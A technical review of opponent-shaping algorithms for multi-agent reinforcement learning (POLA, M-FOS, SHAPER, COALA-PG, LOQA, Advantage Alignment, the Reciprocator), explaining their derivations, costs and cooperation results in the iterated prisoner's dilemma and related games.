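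When player 1 has to model player 2 from its actions, LOLA's prediction depends on how player 1 chooses to encode the model.

In the simplified game, player 2 cooperates with probability q, now one half. If player 1 switched to tit-for-tat, player 2 would gain 0.92 for each unit added to q. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, a model that stores q itself predicts that q will rise to 0.592, while a model that stores the log-odds of q predicts a rise to only 0.506. Both models fit player 2's past moves equally well, so those moves don't show which prediction is right. Zhao and colleagues therefore call LOLA "ill-specified" in this setting.

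One experiment tested how much the encoding of a policy matters to LOLA. The agents stored their own policies as ordinary tables but encoded their models of each other in different ways. Each agent fitted its model directly to the co-player's policy, so there was no sampling noise. The agents learned to reciprocate when the model was an ordinary table or a neural network. When it was a transformed table, they cooperated only 23 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation.

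Only a contrived encoding of the model worsened the results in this experiment. Zhao and colleagues suggest that predicting the co-player's step is fairly robust because that step usually goes towards defection in every state. The agent's own update is less robust because it relies on second derivatives and has to produce reciprocity.

### The proximal operator

POLA starts from another way of describing a gradient step. For a loss f, a current point v and a step size λ, the proximal operator is

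prox(v) = argminₓ [ f(x) + ‖x − v‖² / (2λ) ]

where argminₓ means the value of x that makes the expression smallest. The operator looks for a point with a lower loss but adds a penalty for moving far from v.

Now replace f with its first-order approximation at v, which is f(v) + ∇f(v)ᵀ(x − v). The expression is smallest where its derivative is zero:

∇f(v) + (x − v)/λ = 0, so x = v − λ∇f(v)

This is an ordinary gradient step, so gradient descent is a proximal method that treats the loss as linear. The approximation can be poor when steps are large. For f(x) = x², v = 1 and λ = 1, the gradient step goes to −1, where the loss is as high as before, while the exact proximal step goes to 1/3.

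The penalty ‖x − v‖² measures distance between parameters, so the result depends on how the agent encodes its policy. POLA measures distance between policies instead, and keeps the full loss.

### Ideal POLA

Write π_θ for the policy that the parameters θ encode, and L for a player's loss, the negative of its return. Zhao and colleagues define player 1's new parameters as

θ¹′ = argminₓ [ L¹(π_x, π_{y(x)}) + β_out D(π_θ¹, π_x) ]

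where y(x) is player 2's predicted response to the policy π_x:

y(x) = argmin_y [ L²(π_x, π_y) + β_in D(π_θ², π_y) ]

D measures how much two policies differ. Zhao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over states. If the old policy cooperates in some state with probability p and the new one with probability r, the divergence in that state is p log(p/r) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − r)), which is zero only if p = r. The penalty strengths β_out and β_in control the step sizes, with a larger penalty giving a smaller step.

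The two minimisations are nested. For each policy it considers, player 1 works out how player 2 would respond. It then chooses the policy that gives the best result after that response. As in LOLA, player 1 assumes that player 2 improves its own return without trying to influence anyone.

In the simplified game with β_in = 1, player 1 predicts that tit-for-tat would lead player 2 to raise q from 0.50 to 0.70. It predicts that player 2 would instead lower q to 0.29 if player 1 cooperated equally often whatever player 2 did. These predictions are the same whether the model of player 2 stores q, its log-odds or network weights that can produce any value of q.

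### The invariance theorem

Zhao and colleagues call an update rule invariant to policy parameterisation if it gives the same new policies whenever it starts from the same old policies, even if the new parameters differ. They prove that ideal POLA is invariant in this sense, provided each minimisation has a unique solution.

To prove this, suppose two sets of parameters for player 2 encode the same policy. They enter the inner minimisation only through D(π_θ², π_y), which is the same for both, so player 1 predicts the same response to every policy it considers. The first term of the outer minimisation is therefore the same. Player 1's old parameters enter only through D(π_θ¹, π_x), so two encodings of the same old policy also give the same second term. Since both terms are unchanged, the outer minimisation has the same solutions.

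Taken literally, the assumption of unique solutions fails for neural networks, because many sets of weights encode the same policy. These ties are harmless, since the agent behaves the same way whichever set it adopts. A tie between two different policies is more serious, because the theorem doesn't determine which one the agent would choose.

Zhao and colleagues reply that ties are not a problem in practice, because their algorithms approximate each minimisation with a series of gradient steps. These steps do produce a definite answer, but when an objective has several local minima, the one they reach can depend on the encoding. The practical algorithms therefore lose part of what the theorem guarantees.

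The theorem also doesn't show that POLA leads to cooperation, since a rule that made every agent defect would be invariant too. POLA doesn't solve the problem from the Tandem game either, because two POLA agents each wrongly assume that the other is not trying to shape them. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that POLA is not consistent in the sense that COLA is. COLA and SOS are not invariant, and Zhao and colleagues leave invariant versions of them to future work.

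### LOLA as an approximation to POLA

Replacing each player's loss with its first-order approximation, and D with the squared distance between parameters, turns ideal POLA into LOLA. With β_in = 1/(2λ), the solution of the inner minimisation is then player 2's ordinary gradient step, θ² − λ∇₂L². The outer minimisation gives one gradient step on player 1's loss after player 2's predicted step, which is the direct form of LOLA.

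### Outer POLA

Solving both minimisations exactly is usually impossible, so Zhao and colleagues test two approximations. Outer POLA is for games with an exact formula for the return. It keeps the outer minimisation but predicts player 2's response with a single gradient step:

1. Make a copy x of player 1's parameters.
2. Calculate player 2's gradient step in response to π_x.
3. Move x a small step that lowers player 1's loss after player 2's step, plus the penalty β_out D. Differentiate through step 2 while doing so.
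4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until x stops changing.

The penalty averages the KL divergence equally over the five states, including states that the players rarely reach.

This version is no longer invariant to how player 2's policy is encoded, because player 2's predicted step is still an ordinary gradient step. As a result, the published code, Silent-Zebra's *Proximal Learning with Opponent Learning Awareness (POLA)*, uses a different step size for player 2 depending on the encoding, which an invariant method would not need to do. At f = 1.1, the step size is 5 when policies are tables and 0.3 when they are neural networks.

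Even after tuning, outer POLA was still somewhat sensitive to how a policy was written down. At f = 1.1, agents with ordinary tables cooperated 94 per cent of the time in the first round, compared with 60 per cent for agents with transformed tables. The gap was much larger for LOLA, whose agents with transformed tables almost never cooperated in the first round.

### POLA-DiCE

In games where agents must estimate returns from play, Zhao and colleagues use POLA-DiCE. It approximates both minimisations with a fixed number of gradient steps, M for the outer one and K for the inner one:

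1. Make a copy x of player 1's parameters.
2. Make a fresh copy y of player 2's parameters.
3. Play a batch of episodes with π_x and π_y, and move y one step that lowers player 2's loss plus β_in D. Repeat this K times.
4. Play another batch with π_x and the updated π_y. Move x one step that lowers player 1's loss plus β_out D, differentiating through all K steps in 3.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until x has moved M times, then adopt x.

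Here D averages over the states in the batch, so behaviour in states the players did not visit does not affect it.

The penalties have no effect on the first step of either loop, because each copy starts identical to the original policy, where D is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. With K = 1, player 2's predicted step is the same as in LOLA for any β_in, and with M = 1 the same is true of player 1's own step. POLA-DiCE gets closer to invariance only as the number of steps grows.

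Taking more steps per update requires more play. For the prisoner's dilemma with memory of all earlier rounds, Zhao and colleagues used M = 200 and K = 2, with batches of 2,000 episodes of 50 rounds. Each update then takes 200 × 3 = 600 batches, or 60 million rounds of the game. But one POLA update includes 200 changes to the policy, so comparing whole updates exaggerates how much more play it needs than LOLA. POLA-DiCE played three batches per change, and LOLA played two.

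Memory is a tighter constraint, because differentiating through K steps requires storing all of them, which leaves less room for large batches. Zhao and colleagues found that taking more inner steps in the coin game didn't make reciprocity more consistent, and suspected that smaller, noisier batches were the reason. After fixing bugs in the code, Silent-Zebra published new coin-game settings that raised K from 2 to 4 and halved the batch size to 1,000.

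Training POLA was slow even with two agents. Zhao and colleagues report that one coin-game run took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. In *LOQA*, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) report that POLA took 8 hours on a faster processor, while their own method, which does not simulate the co-player's learning steps, took 2. They also argue that more complicated games may require a larger K, and so more time and memory.

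Reusing old episodes would reduce the number of new ones needed. Zhao and colleagues tried this in a variant modelled on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that takes several steps on the same data. Agents learned reciprocity much less consistently when the outer loop reused episodes. Reusing them only in the inner loop saves fewer episodes, and saves none when K = 1.

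POLA-DiCE can also work without access to the co-player's parameters. Between updates, the agent instead trains a network on 200 batches of real play to predict the co-player's moves. It still needs the co-player's rewards, and Zhao and colleagues gave it an accurate simulator of the game.

### The version for N agents

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues extend POLA to any number of agents. Agent 1 again chooses the policy that minimises its loss after the others have responded, plus the penalty for changing its own policy. For each co-player i, it predicts the response

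yᵢ(x) = argmin_y [ Lⁱ(π_x, π_y, all other current policies) + β_in D(π_θⁱ, π_y) ]

Agent 1 then evaluates its policy against all the predicted responses together. As in LOLA's n-player rule, the predictions leave out how the co-players respond to each other.

This can go wrong, for example, in a three-player contribution game with f = 2, where each unit contributed returns 2/3 to every player. Suppose player 1 considers contributing only if both others contributed in the previous round. Player 2 contributes with probability 0.7 and player 3 with probability 0.4, regardless of earlier rounds.

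A contribution reduces player 2's reward by a net 1/3. It leads agent 1 to contribute in the next round only if player 3 has also contributed. With γ = 0.96, player 2 gains by contributing if player 3 does so more than 52 per cent of the time, and the reverse holds for player 3. N-agent POLA therefore predicts that player 2 will contribute less and player 3 more. If the penalty is weak, it predicts that player 2 will almost stop contributing.

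If agent 1 kept to this policy and the other two were naive learners with equal, small step sizes, both would end up contributing. Player 2's probability of contributing would fall at first, but only to about 0.65. By then player 3's probability would have passed 0.52, and both would then rise. Agent 1 would underestimate the benefit of its policy because it ignores the effect of player 3's learning on player 2. A stronger penalty would limit this error by keeping the predicted steps small, but agent 1 would also look less far ahead.

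### The cost of larger groups

Each of an agent's M outer steps takes (N − 1) · K + 1 batches. If all N agents update once, the total number of batches is therefore

N · M · ((N − 1) · K + 1)

This formula and the figures below come from counting the loops in the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues do not give totals for larger groups.

| Number of agents | M = 100, K = 1 | M = 200, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
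| 2 | 400 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 900 | 3,000 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 9,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 38,000 |

With K = 1, the total number of batches grows with the square of the group size, so ten agents need 25 times as many batches as two. Each batch also takes more computation because ten policies choose actions instead of two, which brings the number of individual decisions to 125 times as many. Agents that share one policy could avoid some of this computation by calculating a single update for everyone, but they would no longer be learning independently.

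Zhao and colleagues prepared for larger groups in one respect, by giving their neural networks each player's last move as a separate input. The number of inputs therefore grows in proportion to the number of players, whereas it would double with each added player if every combination of moves had its own input.

The POLA paper does not test the N-agent version. It proposes doing so in future work, using the N-player prisoner's dilemma and larger simulated environments. The published code has a setting for the number of agents, but every listed command that includes it sets it to 2.

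No test of N-agent POLA appears to have been published by December 2026. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) reports opponent-shaping experiments with three to five players, but they used LOLA and a method called SHAPER, and the paper mentions POLA only as earlier work. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) also studies more than two agents, but with a later method called Advantage Alignment. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) considers only two players, on the grounds that an agent with a single opponent can tell who defected and direct its punishment at that opponent.

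## Later methods that do not differentiate through the other agent's update

LOLA and POLA both differentiate through simulated learning steps of the co-player, which requires a model of how it learns. Researchers have since found two ways to avoid this. An agent can let the co-player actually learn, and discover by trial and error which behaviour steers it well. Or the agent can change how much the co-player gains from each of its actions, assuming the co-player will come to prefer the more valuable ones.

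### Shaping as a meta-game

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treat the co-player's whole learning process as a game of its own, the meta-game. Each step of the meta-game is an episode of the original game, after which the co-player updates its policy. In their method, M-FOS, the meta-game has these parts:

- The state consists of the policies that all players used in the previous episode.
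- The shaper's action is its choice of policy for the next episode.
- The shaper's reward is its return from that episode.

A series of such steps makes up a meta-episode, which lasts 100 steps in Lu and colleagues' matrix games. The co-player then resets to a fresh starting policy and a new meta-episode begins. The shaper trains a meta-policy, which picks its policy for each episode, to maximize its total reward over the meta-episode. A move that lowers the shaper's immediate reward is therefore worthwhile if it leads the co-player to a better policy dozens of updates later, a much longer horizon than LOLA's.

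The shaper can train its meta-policy with a standard method such as PPO, or with a genetic algorithm. It doesn't need the co-player's rewards, its learning rule or any second derivatives, but it must observe the co-player's behaviour. In the matrix games, Lu and colleagues let it see the co-player's policy directly. In the coin game it sees only past play, so one network summarises earlier episodes and passes the result to a second network, which chooses the moves.

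The definition of the meta-game covers any number of co-players, because the state includes all their policies and the environment includes all their learning rules. But the state grows with each added player, and Aghajohari and colleagues point out that the problem also becomes harder as the policy networks become larger.

Two M-FOS agents do not assume that the other is a naive learner, as LOLA agents do, because neither has a built-in model of the other. But they learn independently in the meta-game, so they can settle on a bad equilibrium there, as naive learners do in the original game. Lu and colleagues therefore pair each M-FOS agent with a naive learner at the start of training, then gradually lower the probability of such pairings from 1 to 0, until M-FOS agents play only each other.

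### One network with two kinds of memory

In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two things a shaper has to remember. History is what has happened so far in the current episode, and an agent needs it to retaliate against a defection. Context is what happened in earlier episodes, which shows how the co-player is learning.

Context matters because the shaper updates its parameters only once per meta-episode. Without context, the shaper would follow the same policy in every episode, and the co-player could learn the best reply. In rock-paper-scissors, such a shaper could do no better than play all three moves at random. A shaper with context can see when the co-player has adapted to one pattern of play and switch to another.

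M-FOS handles history and context with separate networks. Khan and colleagues' method, SHAPER, uses a single recurrent network, which carries a set of numbers called the hidden state from one move to the next. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a co-player and set SHAPER's hidden state to zero.
2. Play an episode, updating the hidden state after every move.
3. Let the co-player update its policy. Restart the game but keep the hidden state.
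4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the meta-episode ends.
5. Update SHAPER's parameters to increase its total reward over the meta-episode.

Co-players usually learn from a batch of games played in parallel, but each copy of SHAPER's hidden state records only one of those games. Khan and colleagues therefore tested mixing each hidden state with the average over the batch. This helped M-FOS in some environments, but SHAPER usually worked without it.

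SHAPER trains its meta-policy with evolution strategies, which try many small random changes to the parameters and move towards those that earned more reward. In the long-horizon games tested, no other training method was effective.

### Crediting an action for its effect on learning

Meulemans and colleagues identified a reason why ordinary policy gradients work poorly in the meta-game. Suppose the co-player learns from B parallel games. An action in one game affects the rest of that game. It also makes up roughly 1/B of the data behind the co-player's next update, which changes all B games in the following episodes. An ordinary policy gradient credits the action only with what happens later in its own game. With B = 100, it leaves out the action's effect on the other 99 games through the co-player's learning.

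Their method, COALA-PG, corrects the credit. For each action, it adds up

(1/B) × the remaining return from the same game in the current episode

\+ (1/B) × the returns from all B games in later episodes

and then sums the resulting gradient terms over the batch instead of averaging them. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average. They also show that M-FOS gives the current episode too much weight, so that the signal from shaping gets lost. This may be part of the reason why Khan and colleagues had success only with evolution strategies, though the two groups used different games and networks.

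Like SHAPER, COALA-PG uses one recurrent network that remembers earlier episodes. Unlike LOLA, which differentiates through a simulated update, it observes the co-player's real updates, so it needs neither the co-player's parameters nor its learning rule. Meulemans and colleagues derive the direct form of LOLA as a special case of COALA-PG, so the two methods can optimize the same objective.

Observing real updates takes many games. If a co-player learns from 1,000 games at a time and a meta-episode covers 100 of its updates, the shaper plays 100,000 games before making its first update. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) cites an earlier analysis in describing the sample complexity of M-FOS as exponential. It also criticizes the requirement that the shaper be able to reset its co-player repeatedly, which is possible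 in a simulator but not with a rival's deployed agent. A shaper can still train on simulated co-players and then play against real ones, provided they learn in a similar way.

### Changing what the co-player's actions are worth

Aghajohari and colleagues avoid both simulated updates and repeated learning runs. Their method, LOQA, starts from the co-player's action values. The action value Q²(s, b) is the return that player 2 can expect if it takes action b in state s and then follows its usual policy. LOQA assumes that player 2 chooses better actions more often, according to the formula

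π̂²(b|s) = exp Q²(s, b) / Σ_b′ exp Q²(s, b′)

Player 1's policy affects these values because it determines how player 1 responds to each action. Player 1 can therefore differentiate π̂² with respect to its own parameters θ¹ and it adds the result to its ordinary policy gradient.

In the simplified prisoner's dilemma used earlier for LOLA, player 2 gains 2γ(a − b) − 1 more from cooperating than from defecting, where a and b are player 1's probabilities of cooperating after player 2 cooperates and after it defects. If player 1 cooperates half the time in both cases, the difference is −1, and LOQA's formula predicts that player 2 will cooperate 27 per cent of the time. If player 1 switches to tit-for-tat, the difference becomes 0.92 and the predicted rate rises to 72 per cent. LOQA's prediction, unlike LOLA's, does not use a learning rate or player 2's parameters.

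In practice, player 1 uses the rest of the episode to estimate the value of the action player 2 took, and differentiates that estimate with DiCE. It takes the values of the other actions from a network trained to predict them. Player 1 can use its own network for this, but training it requires player 2's rewards. The formula also only approximates a real learner. For instance, it never assigns cooperation a probability of 1, however strong player 2's incentive to cooperate.

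### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified LOQA's update so that it needed only ordinary policy gradients. Their formula uses advantages. Player 1's advantage in round t (A¹ₜ) measures how much better the two players' actions in that round were for player 1 than the average it could expect in that state.

The derivation assumes that each player learns to maximise its own return and that player 2 chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βQ²), where β sets how strongly it favours better actions. The derivation then has four steps, in which all gradients are with respect to θ¹.

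1. When player 2's policy depends on θ¹, the gradient of player 1's return is the average over episodes of Σₜ γᵗ A¹ₜ (∇ log π¹(aₜ|sₜ) + ∇ log π̂²(bₜ|sₜ)). The second term inside the brackets is the shaping term.
2. Leaving out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, the shaping term is approximately β∇Q²(sₜ, bₜ).
3. Player 1 influences Q²(sₜ, bₜ) through its actions in later rounds. By the standard policy gradient formula, the effect of a later action depends on A², player 2's advantage in that later round.
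4. The result is a sum of products, each multiplying player 1's advantage in an earlier round by player 2's advantage in a later one. Collecting all the products that belong to player 1's action in round t gives the formula below.

A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

Player 1 then learns by an ordinary policy gradient, using A*ₜ in place of A¹ₜ. The sum in brackets measures how well the interaction has gone for player 1 so far, and A²ₜ shows whether the current round is good or bad for player 2.

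Suppose βγ = 0.9, and that player 1 takes an action that benefits itself (A¹ₜ = 0.5) and harms player 2 (A²ₜ = −1). The modified advantage then depends on the past:

- If player 1's past advantages sum to +2, it is 0.5 + 0.9 × 2 × (−1) = −1.3, and player 1 becomes less likely to repeat the action.
- If they sum to −2, it is 0.5 + 0.9 × (−2) × (−1) = +2.3, and player 1 becomes more likely to repeat it.

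The same action is therefore discouraging to learn after good treatment and worth learning after bad treatment. In experiments that switch off parts of the shaping term, Duque and colleagues give each combination of signs a name:

| Player 1's past advantages | Player 2's current advantage | Effect of the shaping term on player 1's action | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Encourages it | Cooperative |
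| Positive | Negative | Discourages it | Empathetic |
| Negative | Positive | Discourages it | Vengeful |
| Negative | Negative | Encourages it | Spiteful |

The derivation leaves some doubt about how much weight to give the distant past. Carrying the discount factors through all four steps leaves the past advantages undiscounted, but the published formula discounts them. Duque and colleagues' implementation instead sums the undiscounted past advantages and divides by 1 + t, because this worked better in practice.

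"Advantage Alignment Algorithms" also proves that LOLA's shaping term consists of products of the two players' advantages, under a restrictive assumption about how player 2 encodes its policy. LOQA's shaping term is the same as Advantage Alignment's, except that each past advantage is multiplied by an extra factor, which is small when player 2's move was almost certain. A third theorem states that players already at a Nash equilibrium stay there under Advantage Alignment. This holds for both mutual defection and mutual tit-for-tat, so the theorem doesn't show which equilibrium the players will reach.

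Advantage Alignment works without simulating updates, computing second derivatives or resetting the co-player. But like LOQA, it needs the co-player's rewards, which it uses to estimate the co-player's advantage, A².

### Advantage Alignment with more players

For player i in a group of N, Duque and colleagues give the formula

Aⁱ*ₜ = Aⁱₜ + βγ (Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k} Aⁱₖ) Σ_{j≠i} Aʲₜ

Advantage Alignment adds up the current advantages of all the co-players and multiplies the total by player i's own past advantages. Each extra player adds only one more advantage to estimate, so computation grows far more slowly with the number of players than in N-agent POLA.

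The simplicity has a drawback that follows from the formula, though Duque and colleagues do not report it. The weight from player i's own past is the same for every co-player, so the rule cannot single out the one who defected. Suppose player 2 has repeatedly harmed player 1, whose past advantages now sum to −2, while player 3 has done nothing wrong. Player 1 can take an action that makes player 2 lose one point or an action that makes player 3 lose one point. With βγ = 0.9, the shaping term is 0.9 × (−2) × (−1) = +1.8 in both cases, so player 1 learns to harm player 3 as readily as it harms player 2.

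As the group grows, player i's past advantages also become a poorer record of how others treated it. Suppose everyone contributes half the time in the five-player contribution game with f = 2, and only immediate payoffs count. Each co-player's choice then moves player i's advantage up or down by 0.2, and player i's own choice moves it by 0.3. If player i withholds its contribution and exactly two of the other four contribute, its advantage is +0.3, even though the others contributed no more than average. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the co-player's choice moves the advantage by 1 and the player's own choice by only 0.5, so the sign shows whether the co-player cooperated.

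### Rewarding an agent for returning influence

Zhou and colleagues measure one player's effect on another more directly. They define the value influence of player i on player j as j's expected return given everyone's actions, minus j's expected return when i's action is averaged over i's policy and the other players' actions are held fixed. Holding those actions fixed separates i's contribution from the other players'.

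Their agent, the Reciprocator, keeps an influence balance with its co-player i. After each round it updates the balance:

B(t) = B(t − 1) + (i's influence on the Reciprocator) − (the Reciprocator's influence on i)

A positive balance means that the co-player has given more than it has received. In each round, the Reciprocator earns an additional reward equal to

B(t − 1) × (its current influence on i)

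This reward is positive when the agent helps a co-player with a positive balance or harms one with a negative balance. The agent subtracts its own influence from the balance to bring it back toward zero, so one defection does not lead to endless punishment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players have been cooperating half the time and only immediate payoffs matter, cooperating has an influence of +1 and defecting has an influence of −1. If the co-player then cooperates while the Reciprocator defects, the balance rises from 0 to 1 − (−1) = 2. In the next round, the Reciprocator gets an extra reward of +2 for cooperating or −2 for defecting, and this difference of 4 outweighs the 1 point it loses by cooperating. The balance does not change when both players make the same choice.

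The Reciprocator learns by standard reinforcement learning alongside its co-player. It needs no knowledge of the co-player's learning rule and no repeated runs, though it does observe the co-player's rewards. The method changes the agent's objective, so the game may no longer be a dilemma. Zhou and colleagues concede that this objection has some merit when both players are Reciprocators, but reply that the extra reward is for responding in kind, which can lead to punishment as well as cooperation.

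When a co-player always cooperates, its action matches its average behaviour, so its measured influence falls to zero. The extra reward then fades and the Reciprocator starts to exploit the co-player. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with a naive learner, the co-player then defected more often, which made its influence measurable again, and the Reciprocator returned to cooperating. This cycle repeated during training. Estimating the averages from several past episodes makes the baseline slower to change and harder for a co-player to manipulate.

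The Reciprocator's balance is defined for one particular co-player, so an agent in a group would keep a separate balance for each. Zhou and colleagues only run experiments with two agents and give no rule for combining several balances. The obvious choice is to add up the rewards from each balance. If player 2 had a balance of −2 and player 3 a balance of +1, the agent would then earn +2 for harming player 2 by one point and −1 for harming player 3 by the same amount. Unlike Advantage Alignment, this rule would direct the punishment at the player who deserved it.

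Separate balances would not help in the contribution game, though. A contribution benefits every co-player by the same amount v, so the combined reward is v times the sum of all the balances, and a single balance for the whole group would give the agent the same incentive. Knowing who defected is useful only if the game lets an agent treat co-players differently.

### Reciprocity without the other player's rewards

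LOQA, Advantage Alignment and the Reciprocator all need the co-player's rewards. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, from October 2026, removes this requirement by having an agent use its own action values as a stand-in for the co-player's. Write Q(s, x, y) for the agent's value of playing x while the co-player plays y. A learned model predicts the co-player's response, c, to each action a that the agent might take. The agent then trains a cooperative policy to maximise

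Q(s, a, y) + α Q(s, c, a)

The second term measures what the agent would get in the co-player's position. Changing the plus sign to a minus sign gives the objective for a second, hostile policy, which the agent learns at the same time.

In that paper's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. If α = 1 and only immediate payoffs count, then against a co-player that will cooperate, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting is worth 4 + 0 = 4. Against one that will defect, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2. The cooperative policy therefore cooperates in both cases, so a selfish learner can exploit it, as the experiments confirmed.

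To prevent this, the agent keeps a tally of how much less it receives than it would expect from a cooperative co-player. In the example, each defection against it adds 3. When the tally passes a threshold, the agent follows its hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then resets the tally and returns to cooperation. As in Lerer and Peysakhovich's method, the retaliation rule is designed by hand, but this agent needs neither policies trained in advance nor its partner's rewards.

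Swapping roles makes sense only if both players have the same actions and similar incentives, although their payoffs needn't be equal. The tally records the agent's own loss but not who caused it, so in a larger group the agent would need another way to identify which agent was responsible.

### Why learning-aware agents cooperate

An agent that can steer a naive learner has no obvious reason to steer it towards a fair outcome. Meulemans and colleagues argue that such an agent first learns extortion, a conditional strategy under which the co-player's best response gives the extortioner the larger share of the gains. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that extortion strategies exist in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

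Suppose player 1 cooperates 60 per cent of the time after player 2 has cooperated, and never after player 2 has defected. With the payoffs and discount factor used for LOLA, player 2 gains 2 × 0.96 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.15 each time it cooperates, so its best reply is to cooperate always. In the long run player 1 then scores −0.6 per round, better than the −1 of mutual cooperation, while player 2 scores −1.8, slightly better than the −2 of mutual defection. A naive learner will learn to cooperate on these terms because it adapts to whatever its co-player rewards.

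Now suppose both players follow player 1's rule. Each cooperates only 60 per cent as often as the other did in the previous round, so cooperation dies out and both end up with −2. But each player's attempt to extort also rewards the other for cooperating, so both have a reason to cooperate more. This calculation gives only the direction of the first step, because players who also become more willing to cooperate after a defection weaken each other's incentive to cooperate. In Meulemans and colleagues' experiments, though, pairs that had learned to extort naive learners went on to cooperate with each other.

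The argument implies that learning-aware agents need to play against naive learners as well as each other. Naive learners lead them from mutual defection to extortion, and play against other learning-aware agents turns extortion into cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues tested this in the prisoner's dilemma with exact gradients. Mixed groups learned to cooperate even when the agents started by always defecting, while groups of only learning-aware agents remained in mutual defection. Agents in the unmixed groups never saw a co-player learn within a meta-episode, so their experience gave no evidence that reciprocating would change a co-player's behaviour. The same reasoning explains why M-FOS agents start their training against naive learners.

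### Too much look-ahead

LOLA agents learn to cooperate even without naive learners in the group. Meulemans and colleagues attribute this to how LOLA simulates its co-player. The simulated co-player updates like a naive learner, which gives the agent an incentive to extort it. But it starts from the real co-player's current policy, so after one or two steps it still behaves much like another LOLA agent. Each agent therefore trains against a co-player that is part naive learner and part opponent shaper.

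If this is right, simulating more steps should make cooperation less likely, because the simulated co-player moves further from the real one. Meulemans and colleagues found this effect in LOLA, where two agents scored poorly when they used many look-ahead steps. To find out why, they froze a policy trained with 20 steps and trained a new naive learner against it. The frozen policy extorted the learner, so the low scores came from two agents trying to extort each other, not from unconditional defection. Adding back an ordinary gradient against the real co-player improved the results.

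Simulating more steps therefore does not necessarily help in harder games. It may help an agent see the benefits of reciprocity, but it can also remove the pressure to share them.

### Cooperation from training against varied co-players

The account so far separates agents that learn quickly from agents that observe the learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that one agent can play both roles. Its agents are recurrent networks that remember all 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against fixed players with memory-one policies, each defined by five randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating. The agent is not told which kind of player it faces.

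To do well, the agent has to work out its co-player's strategy during the game and adjust. If co-players were random and responded only to the agent's last move, always cooperating would score better than always defecting against about one in eight of them, those at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. An agent that always cooperated or always defected would therefore score lower than it could against some co-players.

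Adjusting to a co-player within a game, without any change to the network's weights, is a form of in-context learning. It makes the agent resemble a naive learner, except that it adapts over rounds instead of over training updates. Other agents can exploit this through their own, slower weight updates. Weis and colleagues tested each step of this explanation separately:

1. They trained an agent only against random fixed players. Within a game, it learned to give the best response to several different strategies.
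2. They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it.
3. They trained two such extortioners against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within each game and then over the course of training.

When trained in one mixed group, agents learned to cooperate with each other under two training methods. One was a standard policy gradient method, and the other trained a network to predict entire games, then used it to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favour the moves with better results. Neither method models how the co-player learns, and the agents did not need to watch a co-player learn over several episodes.

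Two further experiments support this explanation. When Weis and colleagues removed the random players, the agents ended in mutual defection. The same happened when the researchers kept the random players but told each agent at the start whom it was facing. The second result is more informative because the co-players and payoffs were unchanged. An agent that knows its co-player's identity doesn't need to infer it from play, so it doesn't develop the adaptability that others could exploit.

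The third step was less reliable with the standard policy gradient method. Pairs of extortioners moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Their learning agents also played with only one co-player at a time. In a larger group, an agent would have to infer several strategies at once, and an extortioner would have to extort players whose rewards also depend on everyone else.

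## Experiments with two players and attempts to reproduce them

Most evidence on opponent shaping comes from games between two agents. The papers that introduced the methods use different payoffs, numbers of training runs and opponents, so their scores are hard to compare. In November 2026 Lee and colleagues reimplemented eight of the methods, checked them against their published results and entered six of them in tournaments. They reproduced some of the published results more closely than others.

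### LOLA

Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of LOLA agents and pairs of naive learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with 50 runs for each kind of pair. All agents had memory-one policies. The agents learned from exact gradients in one version and from gradients estimated from play in the other. Mutual cooperation scores −1 per round and mutual defection −2.

| Pair | Average score per round | Reported share of tit-for-tat |
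|---|---|---|
| Naive learners, exact gradients | −1.98 | 20.8% |
| LOLA agents, exact gradients | −1.06 | 81.0% |
| Naive learners, estimated gradients | −1.98 | 20.0% |
| LOLA agents, estimated gradients | −1.17 | 66.4% |

The last column seems to measure the share of the five situations (the first round and the four possible outcomes of the previous round) in which both players acted as tit-for-tat would. It cannot be the share of runs that ended in tit-for-tat, because if a fifth of the naive pairs had learned tit-for-tat, their average score would have been about −1.8. Two players who always defect match tit-for-tat only after mutual defection, which is one situation in five, or 20 per cent. On this reading, 81 per cent means that LOLA pairs departed from tit-for-tat in about one situation in five, and most runs could still have ended in cooperation.

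The same experiment in matching pennies shows that LOLA does more than push agents towards cooperation. One player wins a point if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so there is nothing to gain by cooperating. The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random. LOLA agents reached it 98.8 per cent of the time with exact gradients and 93.2 per cent with estimated gradients, compared with 0 and 13.2 per cent for naive learners. The naive learners kept moving to nearly predictable strategies, which the other player could exploit.

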